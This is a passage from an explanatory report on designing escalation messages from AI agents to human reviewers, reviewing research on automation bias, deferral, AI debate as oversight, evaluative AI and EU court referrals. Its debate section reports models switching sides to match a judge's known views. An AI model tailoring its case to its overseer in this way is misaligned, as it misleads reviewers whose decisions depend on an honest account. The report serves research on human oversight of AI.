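They then asked 198 people to judge 80 deferred photographs each. A quarter of the photographs came with no message, and a quarter came with a deferral notice ("AI model deferred"). Another quarter came with the model's answer, such as "AI model predicts no animal present", and the rest came with both the notice and the answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them.

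| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The approximate figures are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Across both rows, people were right 60.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and 57.8% when they could see it. This difference (p = 0.003) and the benefit of the notice (p < 0.001) are unlikely to be due to chance.

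Both effects are small. With the answer hidden, the notice helped each person get less than one more photograph right out of 20. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred, but did not test this.

### Why wrong answers did more harm

When there was no deferral notice, seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on the photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The photographs the model got wrong were also harder for people. When they couldn't see the model's answer, people were correct on 66.3% of the photographs it got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. The larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people found the wrong answers more convincing.

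This matters because a correct answer can only help someone who would otherwise have been wrong, and a wrong answer can only harm someone who would otherwise have been right. If *s* is the share of those people who switch to the model's answer, then

gain when the model is right = *s* × (1 − 0.663)

loss when the model is wrong = *s* × 0.505

A gain of 5.1 points gives an *s* of about 15%, and a loss of 8.7 points gives about 17%, so people were about equally willing to follow right and wrong answers. The wrong answers had a larger effect because there were more people to mislead than to correct. Many people had already judged the photographs correctly where the answer was right. This rough calculation counts only net changes, but it accounts for most of the gap.

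Two judges who tend to be wrong about the same cases are less useful as checks on each other. People also relied on the model most when they were least confident in their own judgement. Seeing its answer raised their agreement with it by 11.6 points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

### How much of this applies to a policy conflict?

An agent that escalates policy conflicts passes its hardest cases to the reviewer. In the travel case, the reviewer will probably find the two documents as hard to reconcile as the agent did. The escalation message can make the two even more likely to make the same mistake. If the agent missed a precedence clause, its message will leave the clause out, and the reviewer may miss it too.

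The reviewer may also know things the agent doesn't, such as why Finance issued its notice. In that case, they would share fewer mistakes, and seeing the agent's answer might help the reviewer more.

The sizes of the effects may differ in other settings. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better with the deferral notice, though the messages affected them slightly differently. The model gave no reasons for its answers, whereas an agent could quote the policy and explain its view. Showing the model's answers would have improved accuracy overall if the model had been right often enough.

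An agent's high overall success rate is little evidence that it is accurate on the cases it escalates. The Serengeti model was right about nearly all the photographs it kept, but not much better than chance on the rest. Today's agents are far more capable than that 2021 image classifier, but a company should still test its agent's recommendations on escalated cases that turned out to have a correct answer before deciding whether to show them to reviewers.

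Caseworkers apply written rules every day, so they are more like policy reviewers than photograph labellers are. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to the US food-benefits programme SNAP, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots' answers were accurate. That is encouraging for conflicts that have a correct answer, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would help someone choose between two rules that are both in force.

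### When silence looks like an answer

An agent could give only the answers it is sure of and leave out the rest. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment, so every case involved three decisions.

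Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A real agent can't identify its own wrong answers nearly that well.

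The table covers only the diagnoses for which the model's score was likely to mislead.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the necessary ones than they did without AI (42% versus 31%). That increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not, and the margins of error were wide.

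Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the model gave no score for a condition, some clinicians took that as a sign that the patient didn't have it. For example, if the screen showed a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, a clinician might treat the heart failure and assume that the model had found no pneumonia. The visible score might also have made heart failure come to mind more easily.

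Missed treatments rose even though the researchers had tried to prevent the first mistake. Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a model that defers "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

Fatigue or routine may also explain part of the rise, because clinicians always did the cases without AI first. Prior experience with such tools may matter too. Among the 78 clinicians who had used them at work, the share of missed treatments was 35% without AI and 37% when the software hid the score. Among the rest, it rose from 30% to 43%. The researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, and the clinicians with prior experience were also older and more often physicians.

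An escalation message can create the same problem if it recommends some things and not others. Suppose the travel agent recommends a departure time and a hotel but not a fare. The reviewer might assume that the agent saw no problem with the cheaper ticket. A deferral notice should therefore name the open question, for example, "The agent has not recommended either ticket." Sending the other recommendations separately would be safer, since even a compulsory explanation didn't prevent the extra missed treatments.

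### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

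In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

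If the chatbot had been right half the time, these figures would average about 51%, above the 45.8% people scored alone. The Serengeti model was also right half the time, but its answers lowered accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that chance decided which puzzles the chatbot got wrong, so its mistakes weren't concentrated on the ones people found hardest. A real agent's mistakes aren't random, so the photographs are probably a better guide to escalated cases. People were also somewhat more likely to reject the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, perhaps because they could check its reasoning.

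In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy on a puzzle solved without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot's answer was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. A reviewer with a deadline may therefore be much more accurate with a correct recommendation than with none, but much less accurate with a wrong one.

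In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. The experiment introduced both at once, so it can't show which made people more careful.

The term "surrender" may be too strong, because someone who carefully reads a bad explanation and finds it convincing gives the same wrong answer as someone who copies it without thinking. People can also reasonably expect a well-known chatbot to solve a short puzzle, and Shaw and Nave accept that relying on a better system can be sensible. Still, the results show that a reviewer's confidence is a poor check on the agent. If a company asks its reviewers how sure they are, they might report more confidence simply because the agent stated a view.

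### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Seeing the agent's recommendation may also make a reviewer less likely to ask for more information or send the question to HR and Finance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people are much less likely to admit they don't know something when an AI system offers an answer.

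The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a poor strategy.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as a recommendation in an escalation message would. Participants declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. When they could gain or lose money based on their answers, the figures were 39% and 7%. An earlier experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, access to AI advice raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

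Film trivia is very different from company policy, and few useful agents would be wrong nearly every time. A manager would also have more reason than a survey participant to avoid a careless answer. But sending a case to HR and Finance takes time and may look indecisive, whereas a participant could decline a question with one click. If the agent states a preference, the button for sending the case to HR and Finance should be as easy to find as the buttons for the two tickets.

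### Asking for the reviewer's view first

The software could ask for the reviewer's own decision before it shows the agent's answer. An older experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), offers some support for this. It tested three designs meant to make people think before relying on AI advice, one of which asked for a decision first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that picks the design its reviewers prefer may pick a worse one.

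A reviewer who has already committed to an answer can still be talked out of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. During the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always argued for the wrong one. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on the assistant.

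Feedback helped people tell accurate assistants from inaccurate ones. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and those that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

Everyone in these experiments answered first, so we can't tell from them whether answering first protected anyone. Conversations were also much more persuasive than a one-line hint. A written recommendation is more like the hint, so the 48% figure is probably too high for an escalation message.

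The results about feedback are more worrying for policy conflicts, because reviewers may never find out whether they decided well. A company can provide some feedback when the policy owners later settle a question. For example, if Finance confirms that "lowest available fare" meant only the fares HR allows, the company could tell every reviewer who decided such a case and remind them what the agent recommended.

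In the travel case, the software could first show the facts, the policy text and both readings, and ask the reviewer to choose a provisional reply and give a one-line reason. If no reason were required, a reviewer in a hurry might click on either ticket just to see the agent's recommendation. After the reviewer answers, the software would show the agent's recommendation, if it has one, and let the reviewer confirm or change the reply before the agent buys anything. This would take about a minute longer, which is fine at 16:30 but perhaps not at 16:54.

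The software should save both replies. If reviewers often switch to the agent's choice and rarely switch away from it, the recommendation is influencing their decisions. To find out whether it improves them, the company would have to look at cases that had a correct answer, such as those where someone later found a precedence clause.

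## Do reviewers decide better when both sides are argued?

People usually judge better after hearing two advisers argue against each other than after hearing one adviser who is as likely to be wrong as right. This only indirectly supports a two-sided message, which gives the best case for each reading and recommends none. An agent normally recommends the ticket its own analysis favours, so it may be right much more than half the time. Experiments that showed people the evidence for each option without a recommendation have had mixed results.

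Researchers have tested three formats. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and point out faults in each other's case. In evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the software gives the evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes Miller's example of a tool for diagnosing skin cancer, which filters out the unlikely conditions and lists the plausible ones, such as melanoma, with the signs that support or contradict each.

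In the travel case, a consultancy would be a message that argued only for the $410 ticket. A debate would have two agents, one arguing for Finance's rule and one for HR's, reply to each other. The travel message is closest to evaluative AI, because one agent wrote the arguments for both sides and recommended neither ticket.

### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges to answer questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, one right and one wrong but tempting. Advisers who had the story argued for an answer and could show the judge short, verified quotations. In a debate, two advisers defended different answers. In a consultancy, a single adviser defended an answer that the researchers picked at random, so it was wrong about half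 the time. The judge could ask for more rounds but lost a few points for each one.

When people were the advisers, judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. Most of the participants came from New York University's debating team. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancies months after the debates began and the group of advisers changed in the meantime.

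When GPT-4 was the adviser, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 seems to have defended wrong answers too poorly to mislead many judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

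In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a different result on the same kind of question with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. Their software generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Across 953 judgements, 21 human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Judges who read a finished debate did as well as those who could question the debaters. This is encouraging for escalation messages, which reviewers also read as finished text.

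All these models are long out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more recent AI systems are more persuasive than elite debaters, so the results with skilled human advisers are probably a better guide to today's agents than those with GPT-4. Both studies also suggest that more skilful advisers make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, although Khan and colleagues tested this mainly with language models as judges.

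When Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistaken judgements in their human consultancies, they found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of theirs. A debate makes this less likely, because the opponent can quote whatever the adviser leaves out. A message that argued only for the $410 ticket could quote the Finance notice accurately and omit the HR policy, but the case for the $690 ticket would have to quote that policy.

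Judges of debates most often made mistakes because the adviser defending the right answer had used poor evidence. A two-sided message has the same weakness. If the agent overlooks the best argument for HR's rule, the reviewer won't see it, even though the message presents both sides.

An escalation message also has only one round, while a debate has several. Khan and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates the judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either adviser could answer the other. The agent can partly make up for this by including the strongest objection to each case, as the travel message does when it says when each case fails.

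Another result from Khan and colleagues supports putting the policy text above the arguments. A language model judge was more accurate when it saw only quotations from the story than when it also saw arguments, because the arguments helped the wrong side more. The researchers didn't run this comparison with people.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in those experiments knew nothing about the stories and had no reason to prefer either answer, but a reviewer who works in Finance may have a firm opinion about the Finance notice before opening the message.

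Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 matters such as vaccines and masks, and 34 who were sceptical of them. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They answered once on their own and again after three rounds with either one or two GPT-4o advisers. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after.

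| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Overall, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Among the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The gap between the two groups could also be chance (p = 0.13), so it doesn't establish that debate works less well for sceptics.

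Much of the advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. There was no sign that debates were better at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Among judges who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, 33.3% changed to the right one after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, but the difference wasn't significant. A Finance manager who is certain that the notice overrides the HR policy might read a fair case for the policy and still buy the cheaper ticket.

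### How often would a recommending agent have to be right?

A consultant in these experiments is a poor stand-in for an agent that gives a recommendation. The researchers assigned the consultant a side at random and told it to win. Michael and colleagues call this a worst case and chose it partly so that both formats would start from even odds. An agent that gives its honest view should be right more than half the time, and it has no instruction to hide evidence against that view.

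The results do allow a rough estimate of how good a recommending agent would need to be. Let *q* be the share of cases in which a single adviser argues for the right answer. Then

accuracy with one adviser = *q* × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges gave the right answer after 83.9% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37.4% of those with an incorrect one. (These figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge.) Debate gave 70.1%. Setting the two equal,

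0.839*q* + 0.374(1 − *q*) = 0.701

gives a *q* of about 70%. In the story experiment with human advisers, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. An overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one, so a consultant would need to be right about 86% of the time to match the 84% that judges achieved with debate.

These thresholds are approximate, because people would probably follow an adviser more readily if they knew it was usually right, and a real adviser's mistakes would fall mostly on the hardest questions. But the calculation shows that the argument depends on how often the agent is right about the conflicts it escalates. Someone who thinks it is right 95% of the time has good reason to prefer a recommendation. The image-recognition model in the Serengeti study was right on only 57.7% of the photographs it passed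 on, which is below both thresholds.

The estimate also applies only to conflicts that have a correct answer. If HR and Finance never decided which rule should win, there is no *q* to estimate. Michael and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because some of their questions were ambiguous. Their judges could resolve the ambiguity by guessing what the question's author had in mind. They point out that in real use, the answer would have to come from the judge's own situation, goals and values. A reviewer in the travel case would have to decide that way too, however well both sides were argued.

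### Evidence for each option, with no recommendation

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluative AI with an ordinary recommendation. The researchers asked 302 people to estimate whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw an AI model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer it supported. The third group, which used evaluative AI, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

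| | Answer with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The error score (a Brier score) penalises people most for mistakes they were confident about. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others. Its members agreed with far fewer of the model's wrong answers than people who saw a recommendation, but also with slightly fewer of its right ones.

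That trade-off also depends on the model's accuracy. The evaluative group gained 20.6 points when the model was wrong and lost 6.6 points when it was right. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had found the right one, the recommendation would have led to more correct answers overall if the model was right about more than 76% of the houses.

The evidence also misled people who were given no recommendation. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one, but the correct answer was "high". In a smaller follow-up experiment, everyone in the evaluative group chose "medium" for that house. An agent that gathers slanted evidence can therefore determine the reviewer's decision without recommending anything.

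A later experiment, reported in Kornowicz (2024), *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate how likely each was to earn more than the median income. Some had no AI help, while others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against a high income, or both. Those who saw the evidence without a recommendation had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against. Participants paid only limited attention to the evidence.

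The two experiments differ in several ways, so it's hard to say why the results diverged. Le and colleagues showed some evidence on the screen from the start, while Kornowicz hid it behind buttons. Kornowicz also used a more objective task and paid more per answer. An escalation message should probably show both cases in full by default, since a reviewer who has to click for the arguments may never read them.

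Evaluative AI also takes more work to review, because the reviewer has to compare two cases and reach a conclusion instead of checking a single recommendation. Sporsem and colleagues note that Miller's approach takes more mental effort and suits important, infrequent decisions better than fast, minor ones. Kornowicz expected it to be slower and more tiring for the same reason, although Le and colleagues found no difference in time.

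The extra reading for a policy conflict can be short. The two cases in the travel message total about 150 words, while the debates that Michael and colleagues studied averaged about 1,000 words and each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes.

Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. The hospital's clinicians came to trust the tool when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and a simple graph helped them more than technical explanations did. The study covered only nine infants and was about trust, so it doesn't show that the clinicians' decisions improved. But a policy reviewer may likewise care more about checking the agent's case against the policy than about how the agent arrived at that case.

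### Does equal space make a weak reading look strong?

The main objection to two-sided messages is that they can create false balance. If nine out of ten informed people would accept one reading and reject the other, but the agent gives each a paragraph of the same length and tone, a reviewer could easily conclude that opinion is evenly divided. In the travel message, the strained reading of "lowest available fare" as the lowest expected cost would look as plausible as the other two if the agent gave it its own heading and three sentences of argument.

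The debate experiments partly answer the objection. Both advisers had the same word limit even though one was defending a wrong answer, and judges in the story experiments still chose correctly in 84% to 88% of the debates with strong advisers. But the judges knew that exactly one answer was right, which gave them a good reason to look for the flaw in each case. A reviewer who gets two readings of a policy from a company's own software may assume that somebody has already checked that both are reasonable.

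The COVID-19 results show that hearing the wrong side argued can mislead judges. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 15.5% did the reverse. About 13% of the judges who started right changed their minds, compared with about 43% of those who started wrong. Debate helped overall because more than a third of the judges started wrong. If the same rates held in a group where more than about 76% started right, debate would lower the group's accuracy. The rates would probably differ for easier claims, since people are harder to talk out of something obvious. Still, when most reviewers would see the right answer without help, adding a well-written case for the other side may make their decisions less accurate.

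One reply is that the agent can argue both sides and also report how strong each argument is. The tool that Le and colleagues built does this with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*,

weight = log [P(*x* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*x* if *h* is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The weights can also be expressed in words on a seven-step scale from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour".

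In the travel case, the hypothesis could be that Finance meant to end refundable bookings, and the evidence could be that its notice doesn't mention the HR policy. Suppose 80% of notices that replace a policy name it, and 10% of other notices do. The chance of not mentioning the HR policy would then be 20% for a notice that replaced it and 90% for any other notice. With natural logarithms, the weight is log(0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about −1.5, so the omission counts against the hypothesis.

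The agent doesn't have these percentages and shouldn't invent them, but it can give the same reason in words: "The notice does not mention the HR policy, which it probably would if Finance meant to replace it." The reviewer can then correct the weight given to that reason. Le and colleagues suggest that people should be able to discount evidence they know to be unimportant, such as a patient's dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that Finance never refers to other departments' documents can ignore the omission.

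Reporting weights makes the message less neutral, because a reader can add them up, as Le and colleagues' model can do to choose its own answer. If a reviewer reads that there are three strong arguments for the refundable ticket and only one weak argument for the other, they have in effect received a recommendation. If the arguments really are that uneven, leaving out the weights would hide the difference, which is worse.

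### Can one model argue both sides equally well?

To write a two-sided message, the agent must also make a good case for a reading it would reject. Older models often couldn't do this. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to argue for the wrong answer often conceded.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied this with questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 questions and kept the 145 on which each model's answers stayed consistent across rewordings. Many of these involve a conflict between two norms, such as obeying the law and keeping a promise, so they are more like policy conflicts than questions about a story are. The models then debated each other, sometimes for their own view and sometimes against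 it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The models also tended to give more evidence and examples when they argued against their own view. An agent's case for the reading of a policy it rejects could therefore be better written but less convincing than its case for the reading it accepts.

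The judge's own views may also explain the difference in persuasiveness. The judge picked the same side in about 78% to 86% of the repeated trials of each question, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's views mattered a great deal. If language models tend to agree with each other on these questions, a debater defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's view too. No people acted as judges, so we don't know whether a human reviewer would notice any difference.

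When the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. An agent that writes HR's case and then Finance's could give Finance the same advantage. Developers could avoid this by having separate runs of the model write the two cases independently and then letting each add one reply.

The models also often abandoned their own view and chose to defend the judge's side when they learned that the judge was likely to disagree with them. An agent that knows its reviewer works in Finance might write a better case for the Finance notice without being asked. The run that writes the cases doesn't need information about who will read them, so the developer can leave it out.

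A company can also compare the agent with people who believe in each reading. For a set of past conflicts, HR and Finance could each write the case for their own rule, and the agent could write both. Employees who don't know who wrote what would then choose the more convincing version of each case. The developer would separately record which reading the agent preferred. If the agent's versions did well against the departments' only when it preferred the reading, it would not be arguing both sides equally well.

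## What do courts do when they refer a question upward?

When a national court in the European Union refers a question of law to the EU's highest court, it must give the facts, the relevant legal texts and the reasons for its doubt. It may also say how it would answer the question. Such a request is probably the closest long-established counterpart to the message an AI agent sends when it escalates a policy conflict. But the higher court also hears from the parties and can reword the question, while a busy reviewer may have only the message.

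### What a European request contains

When a national court isn't sure what an EU rule means, it can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, for a preliminary ruling. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must ask, unless earlier rulings settle the point or the right interpretation is beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Justice interprets the rule, and the national court uses that interpretation to decide the case, whereas an agent hands over the whole decision to the reviewer.

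The current guidance is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024), known in English as the Recommendations to national courts and tribunals. Apart from the questions themselves, a request must include:

- the subject of the dispute and the relevant facts
- the national rules that may apply
- the reasons for the court's doubt about EU law, and how the EU rule relates to the national one

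If any of these is missing, the Court may refuse to answer. An escalation system could similarly block a message if its policy text field is empty.

The questions must be in a clearly marked part of the request, preferably at the beginning or end, and make sense on their own. About ten pages are often enough for the rest. The Court translates the request, but not its annexes, into all the EU's official languages, so the request itself must include anything that every reader needs. A policy clause that a reviewer can reach only through a link has much the same problem as an untranslated annex.

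The national court may summarise the parties' main arguments if readers need them to understand the case. It may also briefly state how it would answer the questions it is referring. That recommendation is normally optional, whereas it is a standard part of SBAR, the hospital format.

The guidance is firmer when a court asks for a fast-track ruling. The court should then propose an answer if it can, because this helps the parties and other participants prepare their submissions, which saves time. They can also dispute the proposal before the judges decide. In the travel case, however, a reviewer who opens the message at 16:40 would probably read the agent's proposal without hearing from anyone who disagrees with it.

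*Vade mecum* (Szpunar, 2025) gives a model request about an online order that never arrived. Szpunar is the Court's First Advocate General, one of the members who give it independent opinions on cases. In the model, national law requires the customer to try mediation before suing, and the national court asks whether EU consumer law rules this out. The national court explains why the case depends on the answer and mentions a conflicting national ruling, but it doesn't propose an answer.

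The model question is about what a rule means, not who should win. The travel message could separate these too by including a question for Finance: "Does 'lowest available fare' mean the lowest fare of any type, or the lowest fare that HR allows?" The reviewer would still have to choose a ticket before 16:55, but Finance's answer would also help with later trips.

### How often does the Court reach the proposed answer?

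Petrić (2024), in *National Courts Proposing Answers to the Questions Referred for Preliminary Ruling*, read all 720 requests that the Court received between July 2018 and the start of January 2020. In 263 of them (36.5%), the national court gave some indication of its view. In 99, it argued fully for a particular answer. Those requests contained 132 questions, and the Court later gave the proposed answer to 72 of them (54.5%).

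Petrić compares this result to a coin toss. The comparison works for questions with two possible answers, but some have more. If a customs court must choose among five categories for a product, a random guess would be right only a fifth of the time.

The rate varied greatly with how many arguments the two courts had in common:

| Overlap in reasoning | Questions | Court reached the proposed answer |
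|---|---|---|
| Similar or very close | 22 | 22 (100%) |
| About half the arguments | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| Few or none | 91 | 32 (35%) |

The rank of the national court made almost no difference. The Court reached the proposed answer to 33 of 61 questions from courts of last instance and 39 of 71 from lower courts. These figures don't support the common assumption that senior courts are better placed to propose convincing answers because they have more time and expertise.

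### Why agreement doesn't show influence

The Court might have reached many of the 72 answers even if the national courts hadn't given their views, because two competent readers of the same law will often find the same arguments and reach the same answer independently. The table therefore doesn't show that the Court follows a proposal because the national court argued it well.

The table also compares each proposal with a judgment the Court wrote after choosing an answer. A court that rejects a proposal will usually give different reasons from one that accepts it, so disagreement about the answer tends to produce low overlap in reasoning even if the national court's arguments were good.

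In one exception, a German state paid for school transport only for children who lived in that state. The German court and the Court of Justice agreed on nearly every step of the analysis, including that a residence requirement is likely to affect workers from other countries more. But the German court proposed that this requirement was not indirect discrimination, because more than 95% of the workers affected were German. The Court of Justice considered that figure irrelevant and found discrimination.

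Another possible explanation is that the two courts wanted the same result. Petrić classified each proposal by whether it would strengthen EU law, for example by widening its scope or limiting exceptions to it. The Court gave the proposed answer to 49 of the 60 questions where the proposal would strengthen EU law (81.7%), 17 of the 51 where it was neutral (33.3%), and 6 of the 21 where it would weaken EU law (28.6%). Petrić takes this as a sign that the Court leans towards European integration. If so, a national judge who knows this could predict many of the Court's answers without influencing them.

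The classification isn't fully independent of the result, though. Petrić treated the European Commission's support for a proposal as one sign that it would strengthen EU law, and the Commission also argues before the Court. In a few unclear cases, Petrić relied partly on the Court's own judgment to classify the proposal.

The study can't measure how much the proposals influenced the Court, because it has no comparison group and nobody knows how the Court would have answered the same questions without them. Petrić doesn't claim to measure this, and describes the study as an analysis of how courts justify their answers, not of what motivates them.

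A company could make the same mistake when it evaluates its agent. Suppose reviewers choose the ticket the agent recommends 80% of the time. If they would have chosen it 75% of the time without the recommendation, the recommendation raised that rate by only five percentage points. The company can estimate this difference by hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, which a court could hardly do with real disputes.

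### Why judges give or withhold their view

Petrić summarises earlier surveys of and interviews with national judges, which found that some propose answers to the questions they refer because they want to influence how EU law develops. Others do so because they mistakenly think EU law requires it.

Judges who refer a question without proposing an answer worry about looking incompetent if the Court disagrees, or biased towards one party. Some don't have the time, resources or expertise to work out an answer. Others think that interpreting EU law is the Court's job and that their own job is only to ask.

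Some of these reasons hardly apply to an AI agent, which has no career to protect and can draft an answer in seconds. The concerns about expertise, bias and the division of roles do apply, and they matter in deciding whether an agent should recommend an answer.

### The power to reword the question

The Court of Justice can reword a question before answering it, sometimes substantially, as it did in *Alchaster*, a case from Ireland's Supreme Court. The United Kingdom wanted Ireland to surrender a man for prosecution on terrorism charges. After the alleged offences, the UK had made its rules on early release from prison less favourable to him, and he argued that applying the new rules would breach his rights.

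The Irish court asked whether it could conclude that the man had not shown a real risk of a breach, or whether it had to inquire further. Its question listed eight considerations, most of which favoured surrender. For example, British courts had already found the new rules compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the man could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

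Szpunar prints this question alongside the Court's version, which leaves out most of the list. The Court asked whether the Irish authorities had to assess the risk under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights before deciding on surrender. It mentioned that the authorities had already ruled out a breach of the Convention by relying on the UK's general guarantees and the man's right to complain to the human rights court. It answered that they had to make their own assessment.

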